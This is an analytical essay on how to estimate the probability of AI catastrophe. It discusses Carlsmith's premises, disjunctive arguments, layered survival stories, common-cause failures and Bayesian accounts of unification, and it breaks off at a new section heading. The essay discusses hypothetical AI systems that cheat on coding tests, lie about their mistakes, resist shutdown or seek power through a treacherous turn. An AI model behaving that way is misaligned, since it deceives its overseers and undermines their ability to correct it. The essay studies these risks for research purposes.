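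Carlsmith knew about these problems and tried to correct for them. He rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also pointed out that a short list of premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do depend on many conditions.

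He accepted that his total is too low in one respect, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. For instance, scientists might build such a system out of curiosity when nobody has a strong incentive to. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases like this.

A better test is to ask people for the overall probability as well as the probability of each step. The forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of prediction. Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that they gave higher probabilities than he had to the first three premises. But they gave only 25% to trillion-dollar damage, 5% to disempowerment and 40% to that disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. Their median probabilities for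 the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%.

The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but part of it may come from the averaging, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. A single person's answers avoid this problem. The reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to about 44%, but put the total at 65%. He may have been allowing for routes to catastrophe outside the premises, or he may have distrusted the multiplication, which he had said worried him. A gap like this doesn't show which number is wrong, but it is a reason for the person who made the estimates to recheck both.

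People who don't multiply at all usually make the opposite mistake. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from a bag and showed that they overestimated the chance of every event in a chain happening and underestimated the chance of at least one of several alternatives happening. Most preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to betting on one red marble from a bag that was half red. Most also preferred the half-red bag to betting on at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

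*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why people fail to multiply. In everyday life, success at one stage is usually a sign of success at the next, so it makes sense to lower one's expectations only a little at each step. Marbles are different, because each draw is independent. The same habit can mislead people when the steps of an argument have little to do with each other.

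In arguments about AI, people may therefore overestimate the probability of a detailed story about power-seeking and underestimate the probability that at least one story in a list is true. Someone who hears about five independent dangers with a 4% chance each may put the combined risk much closer to 4% than to the correct 18.5%.

### Counting what has to go right

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. He argued that survival needs many things to go right, so Carlsmith was wrong to treat catastrophe as needing many things to go wrong.

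*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) lists some of the things that Soares thinks have to go right to avoid ruin. There has to be some way of using early AGI to prevent the world's destruction, and a leading organisation has to know about and accept it. That organisation needs time, which probably means that it has no competitor for several years or that all its competitors are very cautious. Alignment researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and the technology must not leak. Soares concludes that ruin from misalignment is more than 90% likely within our lifetimes.

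The two ways of counting are logically compatible. If survival requires every item on a list, then catastrophe requires only one of them to fail, and a person with consistent beliefs gets the same answer from either direction, but people who are unsure don't. Someone who has no idea about six questions might give each a 50% chance. Catastrophe then has a 1.6% chance if it requires all six things to go wrong, but a 98.4% chance if survival requires all six to go right. The person knows equally little in both cases, so the claim that needs an argument is that one failure, or one success, would be enough.

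One commenter objected that Soares seemed almost certain that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity, but had not stated this as a premise. Carlsmith's version makes the premise explicit in the steps from misalignment to trillion-dollar damage and from there to permanent disempowerment, which the superforecasters doubted most. Bensinger defended Soares with the first step of his own argument for ruin, that an AGI would easily outdo human scientists. Another commenter said Soares had left out the possibility that a frightening accident would lead to a huge effort to prevent the next one.

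Adding requirements for avoiding catastrophe can also commit the multiple-stage fallacy, by making success look less likely than it is. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, raises this objection. The pessimist says that two dozen things might change once an AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that nobody will solve all the resulting problems on the first attempt. The optimist asks if this is the same reasoning the pessimist mocks elsewhere. If developers have an independent 90% chance of solving each of 24 problems, they have only about an 8% chance of solving them all. But developers who have solved the first 20 are probably very good at this, so their chance of solving each of the last four should be higher than 90%.

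Soares expected the objection and accepted that his requirements are correlated. He thinks they depend on how competent humanity is, and that the evidence on this is discouraging. His main example is Covid, when the United States government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He concluded that however many requirements he listed, the chance of survival could not be lower than the chance that he was wrong about human competence. He wrote that his confidence would weaken most if humanity quickly became much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else.

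This makes Soares's argument easier to assess, because most of the requirements on his long list depend on one shared condition, as in the 9.2% example. Critics can ask how good the evidence about competence is and whether Covid is the right comparison, without having to show that each requirement will be met. For instance, researchers developed effective vaccines in less than a year during the same pandemic. Soares also concedes that some requirements can substitute for others, since a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation.

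People who list routes to disaster can make a similar mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a small overestimate of each route's probability can make the total far too high. If there are 20 independent routes and each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 18%. Someone who thinks each has a 4% chance will get about 56%. People rarely do this arithmetic in public, and more often just say that the case is disjunctive and leave the audience to imagine a large total.

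### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also starts from survival but gives it the opposite structure, describing four ways humanity could survive, any one of which would be enough.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity because the science is too hard | Progress has been fast, with great talent and money behind it |
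| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research on such systems | Each developer gains by continuing, whatever the others do |
| Alignment | The systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity | Humans and AI may compete for scarce resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks accumulate over thousands of years |

"AI Survival Stories" treats its four ways humanity might survive as layers of protection in what safety researchers call a Swiss cheese model, where disaster happens only if every layer fails. It compares the calculation to tossing up to four biased coins in turn, stopping at the first heads. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and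 so on through the fourth.

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets about 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Their estimates for each layer differ by a factor of nine, but multiplying the four failure probabilities makes their chances of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Someone who puts most hope in alignment might give the layers 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which makes the chance of destruction 21.6%.

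Cappelen and colleagues think that the difficulties they describe rule out the optimist's numbers, and that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". They imagine someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus will protect humanity. To put the chance of destruction below 5%, that person must also believe that alignment or oversight would have at least a 75% chance of working if both plateaus failed.

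This usefully challenges anyone who thinks the risk is tiny to say which layer will hold. But Cappelen and colleagues use the same arithmetic as Carlsmith, since destruction requires several failures in a row, so their calculation is open to the same abuse. Adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would cut 6.25% to about 3%. They mention that other survival stories could be added but leave that to the reader. Their numbers also aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years instead of the period to 2070 and count any destruction by AI, including by terrorists who misuse it.

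The conditions are hard to apply here too. Anyone estimating the chance that oversight works has to imagine a world where AI is extremely powerful, governments have failed to ban it, and the systems have goals that conflict with human survival. Governments and companies in that world have probably been careless, so they may be bad at oversight as well. A person who would normally give oversight a 50% chance might give it only 20% in that world, which would raise the 6.25% to 10%. Cappelen and colleagues note that an AI in conflict with humanity would be a problem for alignment and harder to oversee.

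### What nuclear engineers learned about shared causes

Nuclear power plants have several copies of important safety systems so that one can take over if another breaks. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Cables for systems that were supposed to back each other up ran close together, so one of the reactors lost all its emergency core-cooling systems. Operators used other pumps to keep the core covered with water.

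Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. A fire can disable separate cooling systems together. Multiplying the systems' individual chances of breaking down leaves out that possibility, so it would have made losing all of them seem almost impossible.

The engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple correction in the mid-1970s, which engineers call the *beta-factor method*. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a cause that disables every copy. Beta (β) is the share with a common cause. If each of two pumps has a probability *q* of failing when operators need it, then the probability that both fail is approximately:

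βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The chance that both pumps fail is the chance of a common-cause failure plus the chance that the two break down separately. Suppose each pump fails 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail 0.01% of the time. If 10% of the failures have a common cause, both fail about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often. A third pump then barely helps, because common causes still disable all three 0.1% of the time. To do better, engineers have to remove the common causes, for example by routing the cables through different rooms.

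The same reasoning applies to layers of protection against AI, but beta is much harder to estimate. Nuclear engineers can study records of failures at many similar plants, while nobody has a comparable record for AI systems powerful enough to destroy humanity.

A common cause raises the risk of catastrophe when several safeguards must all fail, because it makes them more likely to fail together. When any one of several failure stories would be enough for a catastrophe, a common cause lowers the total risk if each story's own probability stays fixed, because the stories then tend to come true in the same futures. This is why the total in the five-story example falls from 18.5% to 9.2%.

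But a polycrisis argument like Bales's depends on several harms happening together. The chance that two or more of the five stories happen is about 1.5% if they are independent and about 6.6% if they depend on the shared condition. A critic who points out that the listed harms share a cause may therefore weaken an argument that requires only one of them to happen, but strengthen an argument that requires several to happen together.

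### The chance that the argument is wrong

So far the calculations have assumed that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an argument about AI gives a 30% chance of catastrophe, but a reader is only 50% confident that it is sound. If the argument is unsound, the reader would still give catastrophe a 2% chance, for other reasons. The total is half of 30% plus half of 2%, or 16%. Leaving out the 2% would mean treating a flaw in the argument as proof that catastrophe is impossible.

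Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with very small probabilities. Suppose a report gives the chance of a disaster as one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

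The formula can greatly raise very low estimates of AI risk. Suppose someone reaches Thorstad's 0.00002% but allows a 1% chance that the reasoning behind it is badly wrong, and would accept Carlsmith's 5% if it were. Their combined estimate is about 0.05%, some 2,500 times as high. The formula also lowers very high estimates. If someone is 80% confident in an argument that puts the risk of ruin at 95%, and would otherwise put it at 10%, their combined estimate should be 78%. Carlsmith and Soares both make informal allowances for error. Carlsmith says that detailed visions of the future like his are generally wrong, and Soares leaves some chance that his whole model is far off.

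Ord and colleagues say that a small chance of error makes little difference to estimates in the middle, and might change 10% to 10.001%. That applies to arguments as solid as those in a physics safety report, but few people have that much confidence in an argument about superintelligent AI. The reader who was only 50% confident in the argument had to cut the estimate nearly in half.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. A hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Its designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. In an argument about AI, the theory might be wrong about whether trained systems pursue goals at all, and the model might leave out a route to catastrophe or a way of preventing one.

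Calculations can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. *AI Survival Stories* contains a small arithmetic error. For someone who gives each of the four layers between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, it puts the chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower number should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusions.

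Longer arguments have more places for mistakes. One study of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far greater than the risk it reported. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the study's reasoning. The study had relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were.

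A second argument can help, but only if it is likely to hold when the first one fails. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety study, of the Large Hadron Collider, for arranging its arguments this way. The study first argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. If they didn't, black holes would have to lose their electric charge quickly for the collider's to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless. Current physics suggests that they couldn't. If they could, observations of dense stars showed that the black holes would still grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

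For AI, suppose the reader who is 50% confident in the first argument finds a second that would also justify a 30% estimate and has a 50% chance of being sound. If the two are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one is sound, and the reader's estimate rises from 16% to 23%. If the second argument fails whenever the first does, the estimate stays at 16%. Many of the threat models DeepMind's researchers reviewed are close to the latter case, because eight of the ten depend on power-seeking.

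Arguments with different premises can still share a mistake if the same group of people wrote and checked them. Carlsmith notes that the friends and colleagues he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected for being concerned" about it, and he expects this to distort his judgement in ways he can't easily correct. Ord and colleagues suggest using two teams, one that tries to assess the risk objectively and another that tries to prove there is a danger, and having them criticise each other's work in turn. In a debate where some estimates are above 90%, it would make sense to add a third team that tries to prove there is no danger.

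## Deciding how much credit a unifying explanation deserves

If advanced AI systems tend to seek power, that one tendency could lead them to deceive their developers, resist shutdown and collect resources. Some people find this argument more convincing because one idea explains so much. Others trust a list of separate dangers more because it does not depend on one idea. Either preference can change the probabilities that someone like Carlsmith puts into a calculation, so it matters whether the preference is justified. Philosophers of science have studied both preferences, mostly with examples from astronomy and biology.

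### Unification as a mark of truth

*Unification* means that a hypothesis ties together facts that would otherwise seem unrelated. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century English philosopher of science, thought this was the best sign that a theory is true. He used the term *consilience of inductions* for cases where a hypothesis fitted to one class of facts also explains a different class that scientists had not been considering. *Unification and Surprise* (Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, 2025) recounts his best-known example, Newton's law of gravity. The law explained why planets farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it, and then also explained the shape of their orbits and their changing speed, although nobody had seen a connection between these facts.

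Whewell's belief that no false theory could succeed in this way was too strong, because physicists have since found that Newton's law is only approximately right. Many scientists have still reasoned as he did. Darwin, for example, wrote that a false theory could hardly explain so many large classes of facts as well as natural selection does, a remark that Lange (2020) discusses in *Putting explanation back into “inference to the best explanation”*.

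Two later accounts explain why people value unification. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that it does so by using the same few patterns of argument repeatedly. Both were mainly accounts of understanding, and a theory that would help us understand the world if it were true may still be false. Bas van Fraassen concluded that explanatory power reflects human interests and is no reason to think a theory more likely to be true.

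Copernicus's astronomy shows why it matters how much credit a unifying explanation gets. Planets usually drift in one direction against the stars, but sometimes they stop and go backwards for a while. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy explained this by proposing that each planet moves on a small circle, whose centre travels round the Earth on a larger one. Copernicus proposed that the planets, including the Earth, circle the Sun, so Mars appears to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it.

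Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the sky and moves backwards once every 2.14 years. In a basic version of Ptolemy's system, an astronomer could set these two numbers separately by adjusting the speeds of the two circles that carry Mars. In Copernicus's system, one number determines the other. The Earth completes one lap of the Sun each year and Mars completes 1/1.88 of a lap, so the Earth gains about 0.468 of a lap a year and overtakes Mars every 1/0.468, or 2.14, years.

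The historian Thomas Kuhn pointed out that Copernicus's complete system and Ptolemy's both used more than thirty circles, which counts against the common claim that Copernicus's was better because it was simpler. Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, argues that its real advantage was the link between the two numbers, and that this link is a reason to believe the theory.

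### How two facts can support a hypothesis together

Myrvold's argument is Bayesian, which means that it treats degrees of belief as probabilities and uses Bayes's theorem to update them. Let h be a hypothesis, and let e₁ and e₂ be two facts. According to Bayes's theorem, learning e₁ changes the probability of h by this factor:

P(h | e₁) / P(h) = P(e₁ | h) / P(e₁)

So a fact supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis makes the fact more likely than it was otherwise. The same rule applies to both facts together:

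P(h | e₁ and e₂) / P(h) = P(e₁ and e₂ | h) / P(e₁ and e₂)

The next step is to measure how informative the two facts are about each other. If they have nothing to do with each other, the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. Dividing the actual chance of both by that product gives a measure of dependence:

D = P(e₁ and e₂) / (P(e₁) × P(e₂))

D is 1 if the facts are unrelated and greater than 1 if each makes the other more likely. Let Dₕ be the same measure when we assume that h is true. We can then replace the chance of both facts with the product of their separate chances times the measure of dependence, which gives:

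P(h | e₁ and e₂) / P(h) = [P(e₁ | h) / P(e₁)] × [P(e₂ | h) / P(e₂)] × [Dₕ / D]

Myrvold takes logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

support from both facts = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + log₂(Dₕ / D)

The last term, his measure of unification, is positive when the hypothesis makes the facts more informative about each other than they already were. The derivation does not assume that nature is simple or that unifying theories deserve a higher prior probability.

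In the case of Mars, the two numbers together favour Copernicus because his system lets an astronomer work out one from the other. Neither number favours him by itself, because neither system predicts it in advance.

But other theories can get the same credit. In the astronomer Tycho Brahe's system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. This links the two numbers just as well, so the link gives no reason to prefer Copernicus to Tycho. Ptolemy had noticed the link too, and he built a rule into his full system that kept each planet's circles in step with the Sun. Myrvold calculates that this rule lets Ptolemy's system gain as much from the data as Copernicus's does. But Ptolemy's system starts from a lower probability, because nothing else in it gives a reason to expect the rule.

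### An example with two kinds of misbehaviour

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new AI model cheats on programming tasks and whether it lies about its mistakes. One hypothesis is that the two behaviors share a cause, such as a general habit of trying to look successful that training gives some models. The other is that they have separate causes. Before running any tests, the company gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5.

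| Result | Probability if there is a shared cause | Probability if the causes are separate |
|---|---|---|
| The model cheats | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model lies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It does both | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| It does exactly one | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| It does neither | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The numbers for a shared cause would be about right if half of all trained models had the habit, and if those models did each thing 95% of the time and the rest did each thing 5% of the time.

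If the company has only tested for cheating and finds it, the probability of a shared cause stays at 0.5, because both hypotheses made cheating equally likely. Finding only that the model lies would not change it either. But if the company finds both, the probability becomes:

(0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.64

The whole increase comes from unification. Dₕ is 0.45/0.25, or 1.8. Before the tests, the overall chance of both was 0.35, so D is 0.35/0.25, or 1.4. Dividing 1.8 by 1.4 gives about 1.29, and multiplying that by 0.5 gives about 0.64.

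Evidence can also count against the shared-cause hypothesis. If the model either cheats or lies, and a test shows that it doesn't do the other, the probability of a shared cause falls to about 0.17. If it does neither, the probability rises to 0.64, just as if it had done both. A rise in this probability therefore supports the idea that cheating and lying go together, not the idea that AI is dangerous.

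Testing more models would help much more than arguing about one. Suppose the company tests ten, and that under either hypothesis their results are independent of one another. If cheating and lying go together in nine of them (each of the nine does both or neither), the probability of a shared cause rises to about 98%. If they go together in only six, it falls to about 5%. Ten slight variants of one model would be much weaker evidence, because they would probably all behave alike under either hypothesis.

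Even 98% would not show what the shared cause is. Either a habit of trying to look successful or a secret plan to gain power could make cheating and lying go together, just as Tycho's system and Copernicus's linked the two numbers for Mars equally well. To tell the two causes apart, the company would need a test in which they would lead to different results. For example, it could check whether the model also lies when the lie makes it look incompetent but gets it access to more computers.

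### Why a common origin is not enough

Myrvold's *On The Evidential Import of Unification* (2016) argues that the shared cause does not get credit for giving the two misbehaviours a common origin. In its example, you are given two identical lists of ten coin flips. Both lists may record the same flips of one coin, or each may record a different coin. Two fair coins would match on all ten flips only once in 1,024 tries, so the match multiplies the odds of the one-coin hypothesis against the two-coin hypothesis by 1,024.

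Now consider a third hypothesis, that there were two coins and their lists happened to match. It makes the match certain, so the match raises its probability by the same factor as it raises that of the one-coin hypothesis. It is still a poor hypothesis, because it began 1,024 times less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis, and the match only makes them equally probable. The two hypotheses that predict a match get equal credit for it, although only the one-coin hypothesis explains it, by giving the lists a common origin. Myrvold concludes that the credit is for making the lists informative about each other.

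A hypothesis can also give several observations a common origin without earning any credit for unifying them. A patient with chest pain and a rash might have one disease that causes both, or two unrelated diseases that cause one each. If the single disease produces both symptoms as reliably as the pair does, the symptoms support both explanations equally, and the better diagnosis depends on how common the diseases are. If the single disease affects one person in 1,000 and the other two each independently affect one in 100, then one person in 10,000 has both of those, so the single disease is ten times as likely. If the single disease instead affects one person in 100,000, the pair is ten times as likely.

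Someone who already knows that the patient has the single disease learns nothing more about the rash from the chest pain. Likewise, once the company knows that the AI model has the habit, the chance that it lies is 95% whether or not it cheats. Unification supports the more general hypothesis that models either have such a habit or lack it, because before anyone knows whether a model has the habit, cheating is a good sign that it lies.

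### Objections to Myrvold's account

Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, agrees that the evidence gives a hypothesis no extra support for positing a common origin, but thinks that a common origin often affects how plausible the hypothesis is to begin with. In a case like the patient's, if all three diseases are equally rare, the single disease starts out more probable because having two unrelated rare diseases requires a coincidence. This preference follows from ordinary probability and needs no separate rule.

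The same reasoning favors power-seeking over an explanation that needs several equally rare flaws in the same model, but those flaws may be more common. Developers often produce models that cheat on a particular kind of test, while a drive for power strong enough to threaten humanity would be much rarer. As with the diseases, a model can be more likely to have two common flaws than one rare one.

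In 2004, Lange objected to Myrvold that a theory that explains a match should gain more from it than one that treats it as coincidence. Myrvold's answer is the same as for the coins. In 2020, Lange criticised a broader view, defended by the philosophers Peter Lipton, Timothy McGrew and Samir Okasha, that a good explanation gets its credit either because the hypothesis is more plausible to begin with or because it predicts the evidence better. In Lange's example, Ptolemy's system predicts a pattern in the planets' movements only if it includes the rule about the Sun, but the version with the rule had a low probability to begin with. Lange thinks that both versions have the same flaw, an unexplained match between the planets' circles and the Sun, and that a good account of scientific reasoning should not treat this flaw as poor prediction in one version and initial implausibility in the other.

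One reply is that the probabilities are correct in both cases, so the objection is only about how we account for them. Lange agrees that they are correct but wants an account that also identifies the right reason for them. He proposes that the quality of an explanation counts as evidence when we have found that similar facts have explanations of that kind. He also accepts that other evidence can outweigh it. For instance, the Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and about 400 times as far away, so they look the same size from Earth. A common cause would explain this better than coincidence does, but coincidence is more likely to be true.

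Roche and Sober (2019), in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge*, answer some of Lange's earlier arguments. Suppose we know what share of people who get lung cancer after 50 had smoked heavily before that age. If Joe got lung cancer after 50 and we know nothing else about him, that share is the probability that he had been a heavy smoker. Adding that smoking would *explain* his cancer doesn't change the probability. Roche and Sober claim this only for many realistic cases with good data on frequencies, so Lange could still be right about others.

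AI catastrophe is one of the cases without good data on frequencies. Lange's proposal would therefore be useful, but it has to rest on a record of past cases, not on a preference for neat explanations. If researchers had traced many cases of related misbehaviour to their causes and usually found a single one, that would be a reason to expect a single cause in the next case.

### Whether it is surprising that one theory fits

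Castellani and colleagues argue that a common origin can count as evidence if finding a unified theory is surprising. Many sets of facts don't fit any unified scientific theory. So if experts have good reason to doubt that one theory could cover two sets of facts, and someone then finds such a theory, a likely explanation is that the truth is unified.

Let u be the probability, before anyone finds a unified theory, that the true theory is unified. Let s be the chance that some unified theory would fit the known facts even if the true theory is not unified. Once somebody finds a unified theory that fits, the probability that the truth is unified becomes:

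u / (u + (1 − u) × s)

In Castellani and colleagues' example, u is 2/11, or about 0.18. If s is 1, a unified theory was certain to be available anyway, so finding one doesn't change the probability. If s is 0.1, the probability rises to about 0.69. They lower this to 0.66 for the particular theory found, because a different unified theory might be the true one.

They use the same formula to explain why conspiracy theories deserve so little credit. Somebody could invent a secret plot to fit almost any set of events, so s is close to 1, even if a conspiracy theorist is amazed at how many events the plot would explain. They give a more respectable example from the history of languages, where some scholars linked the spread of the Indo-European languages to the spread of farming and others linked it to horse riding. Each story was attractive because it tied two great changes together, but scholars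 had so much freedom in building such stories that somebody was likely to find one that fitted. Genetic evidence since then suggests that the truth is more complicated.

A defender of Myrvold can reply that the surprise is often already part of the ordinary calculation. Castellani and colleagues accept this for one example from particle physics, where a unified theory allows only a small share of the particles that might have existed. The theory gets credit for limiting what physicists should expect to observe, whether or not anyone calls it unified. Castellani and colleagues also admit that someone could reach the same final probability by giving unified theories a much higher initial probability.

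Either way, s has to be low, and in arguments about power-seeking it may be high. Almost any behaviour can help an agent gain power in some circumstances. A power-seeking story can explain resisting shutdown as an attempt to survive, accepting shutdown as an attempt to gain trust, and doing excellent work as an attempt to win wider deployment. People who try to fit such a story to a model's behaviour will therefore usually succeed, whatever the model does, so their success is only weak evidence that the story is true.

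### Forecasts and facts

In Myrvold's formula, e₁ and e₂ are observed facts. Nobody has observed an AI system seize control of a country's weapons, copy itself out of human reach or permanently take over an economy. Someone who points out that power-seeking could lead to all three has listed consequences of the hypothesis, not evidence for it, so the hypothesis can't yet get credit for unifying data.

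The wide range of consequences is still a reason to study the hypothesis. Myrvold warns that people often confuse what makes a theory worth developing with what makes it likely to be true. If power-seeking would cause many different disasters, a discovery about it would be valuable. A research organisation could therefore sensibly spend a lot of money testing the hypothesis while giving it a modest probability.

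Some defenders answer that the theory does explain existing facts, because many agents in markets, politics and biology compete for resources. Such competition supports the weakest of Thorstad's three claims, that power is useful for many goals, and gives some support to the claim that many agents pursue it. But natural selection and economic competition already explain much of this behaviour without any assumption about how AI systems learn their goals. The most useful evidence on the catastrophic claim would come from trained AI systems, especially evidence about which kinds of misbehaviour appear together.

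Observations can support a unifying theory only if other results would have counted against it. If resistance to shutdown is evidence of power-seeking, then acceptance of shutdown must be at least slight evidence against it. A defender may reply that a clever system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. That could be true, but it makes good behaviour by a clever system less informative, and the theory then has more difficulty explaining why such a system would misbehave before then. A more useful version would predict which systems will misbehave and when.

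### The case for using many models

The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for relying on several models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He thought that no manageable model of a complicated system could be general, realistic and precise at once, so every model has to leave out or distort something. This makes it hard to know whether a result comes from nature or from the distortion. Levins proposed building several models that distort different things and looking for results that they share, which he called *robust*.

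One of his examples was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He reached it with three models that represented fitness and inheritance in different ways. If only one had given the result, a critic could have blamed the way that model simplified evolution.

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, extended the idea to measurement and perception in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). We are more confident that a table is real if we can both see and touch it, because whatever fools our eyes probably won't fool our hands in the same way. Jean Perrin's argument for atoms is a famous scientific case. As Myrvold describes, Perrin collected 13 different phenomena that, if atoms exist, each let a physicist calculate the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The 13 results agreed, which would have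 been an extraordinary coincidence if there were no atoms.

Perrin's argument is both robust and unifying. A mistake in one method would not invalidate the others, and the atomic hypothesis makes each measurement informative about the other 12. The best evidence for one idea can be many independent observations that it unifies, so a case for AI risk doesn't have to choose between one deep idea and many independent reasons, as people sometimes suggest.

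Wimsatt also warned that models can agree because they share a mistake. His example was group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because groups with the trait do better than groups without it. By the 1970s, many mathematical models implied that this would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed the models in 1978 and found that they shared several assumptions unfavourable to group selection. One was that migrants from all the groups mix together before they found new groups, which removes most of the differences between groups that selection could act on. When Wade bred groups of flour beetles in the laboratory, selection between groups had large effects.

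Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a more general objection in 1993. If we know that one of several models is true, then anything they all imply is true. But Levins thought all models were partly false, and it isn't obvious why false models should be right where they agree. They may agree only because they share an assumption.

Levins replied that the models in a good set share a plausible core and differ in their other assumptions. If the result holds however those other assumptions vary, it probably comes from the core. This answers the objection only in part, because it shows that the core leads to the result but not that the core is true.

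The eight power-seeking models in the DeepMind review differ about how the misalignment arises and how the takeover happens. To the extent that each is convincing on its own terms, they support the claim that *if* AI systems seek power on a dangerous scale, catastrophe could follow in many ways. They don't support the claim they all share, that AI systems will seek power on that scale.

Agreement among Levins's models was evidence because the models could have given different answers. The stories on a list of AI catastrophes all end in catastrophe because the author looked for stories that do, so their agreement is not further evidence for that ending. A list is still more robust where its stories rest on different assumptions.

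To follow Levins's method more closely, several teams could model the next decades of AI development using different assumptions about how fast AI advances, how many companies lead it and how governments react, without knowing in advance which models would end in catastrophe. If most did, and the teams had not all made the same questionable assumption, the result would be robust in Levins's sense.

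### Whether the world is unified

Someone who tests results for robustness can still believe that one theory explains everything. Some philosophers doubt that such a theory exists. In *The Dappled World* (1999), Nancy Cartwright argues that scientific laws hold within particular arrangements, many of which people have built or carefully shielded from interference. Mechanics predicts very well how a metal ball will fall in a laboratory, but it is much less help in predicting where a banknote will land if the wind carries it across a city square. Cartwright thinks that success with the ball gives us no good reason to assume that mechanics also covers the banknote.

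Many physicists would answer that the same laws govern both, and that the wind is too complicated to calculate. Even if they are right, the laws don't give much help to someone trying to predict where the banknote will land. Similarly, instrumental convergence might be a good guide to an agent with long-term goals and nearly absolute power, the case in which Tarsney found it most useful, and a poor guide to a language model that answers customers' questions. Its success in one setting would not be a reason to trust it in the other.

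Sandra Mitchell defends a different kind of pluralism in *Integrative Pluralism* (2002). One of her examples is how the members of an ant or bee colony come to do different jobs. Some models explain this by genetic differences between workers, some by what workers learn from experience, and some by where in the nest each worker happens to look for work. Mitchell points out that these seemingly competing models can all be correct, because each describes what one cause would do if it acted alone. In a real colony several of the causes may act together, and biologists still have to find out how they combine in each case.

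Accounts of AI misbehaviour may be related in the same way. A model might lie partly because training rewarded answers that looked good and partly because it had learned to imitate a dishonest character. Both causes can be real, so researchers have to find out how much each contributes. Otherwise, a developer who corrects the rewards may find that the model still lies.

The claim that misbehaviour has many causes needs evidence just as much as the claim that it has one. In the example of the company's model, a result that lowers the probability of a shared cause to 0.17 raises the probability of separate causes to 0.83. The company could learn more by training the suspected habit out of the model to stop the cheating. If the lying stopped too, that would be good evidence that the habit caused both. If the model stopped cheating but still lied, the company would have to look for another cause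 of the lies.

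## What accident research and medicine learned about single and multiple causes

Doctors and accident researchers have long tested suspected causes by removing them and watching whether the disease or accidents stop. For more than a century, they have argued about whether a disease or a kind of accident has one cause or many. They have had thousands of cases to draw on, and they have often changed their minds.

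### Blaming the worker

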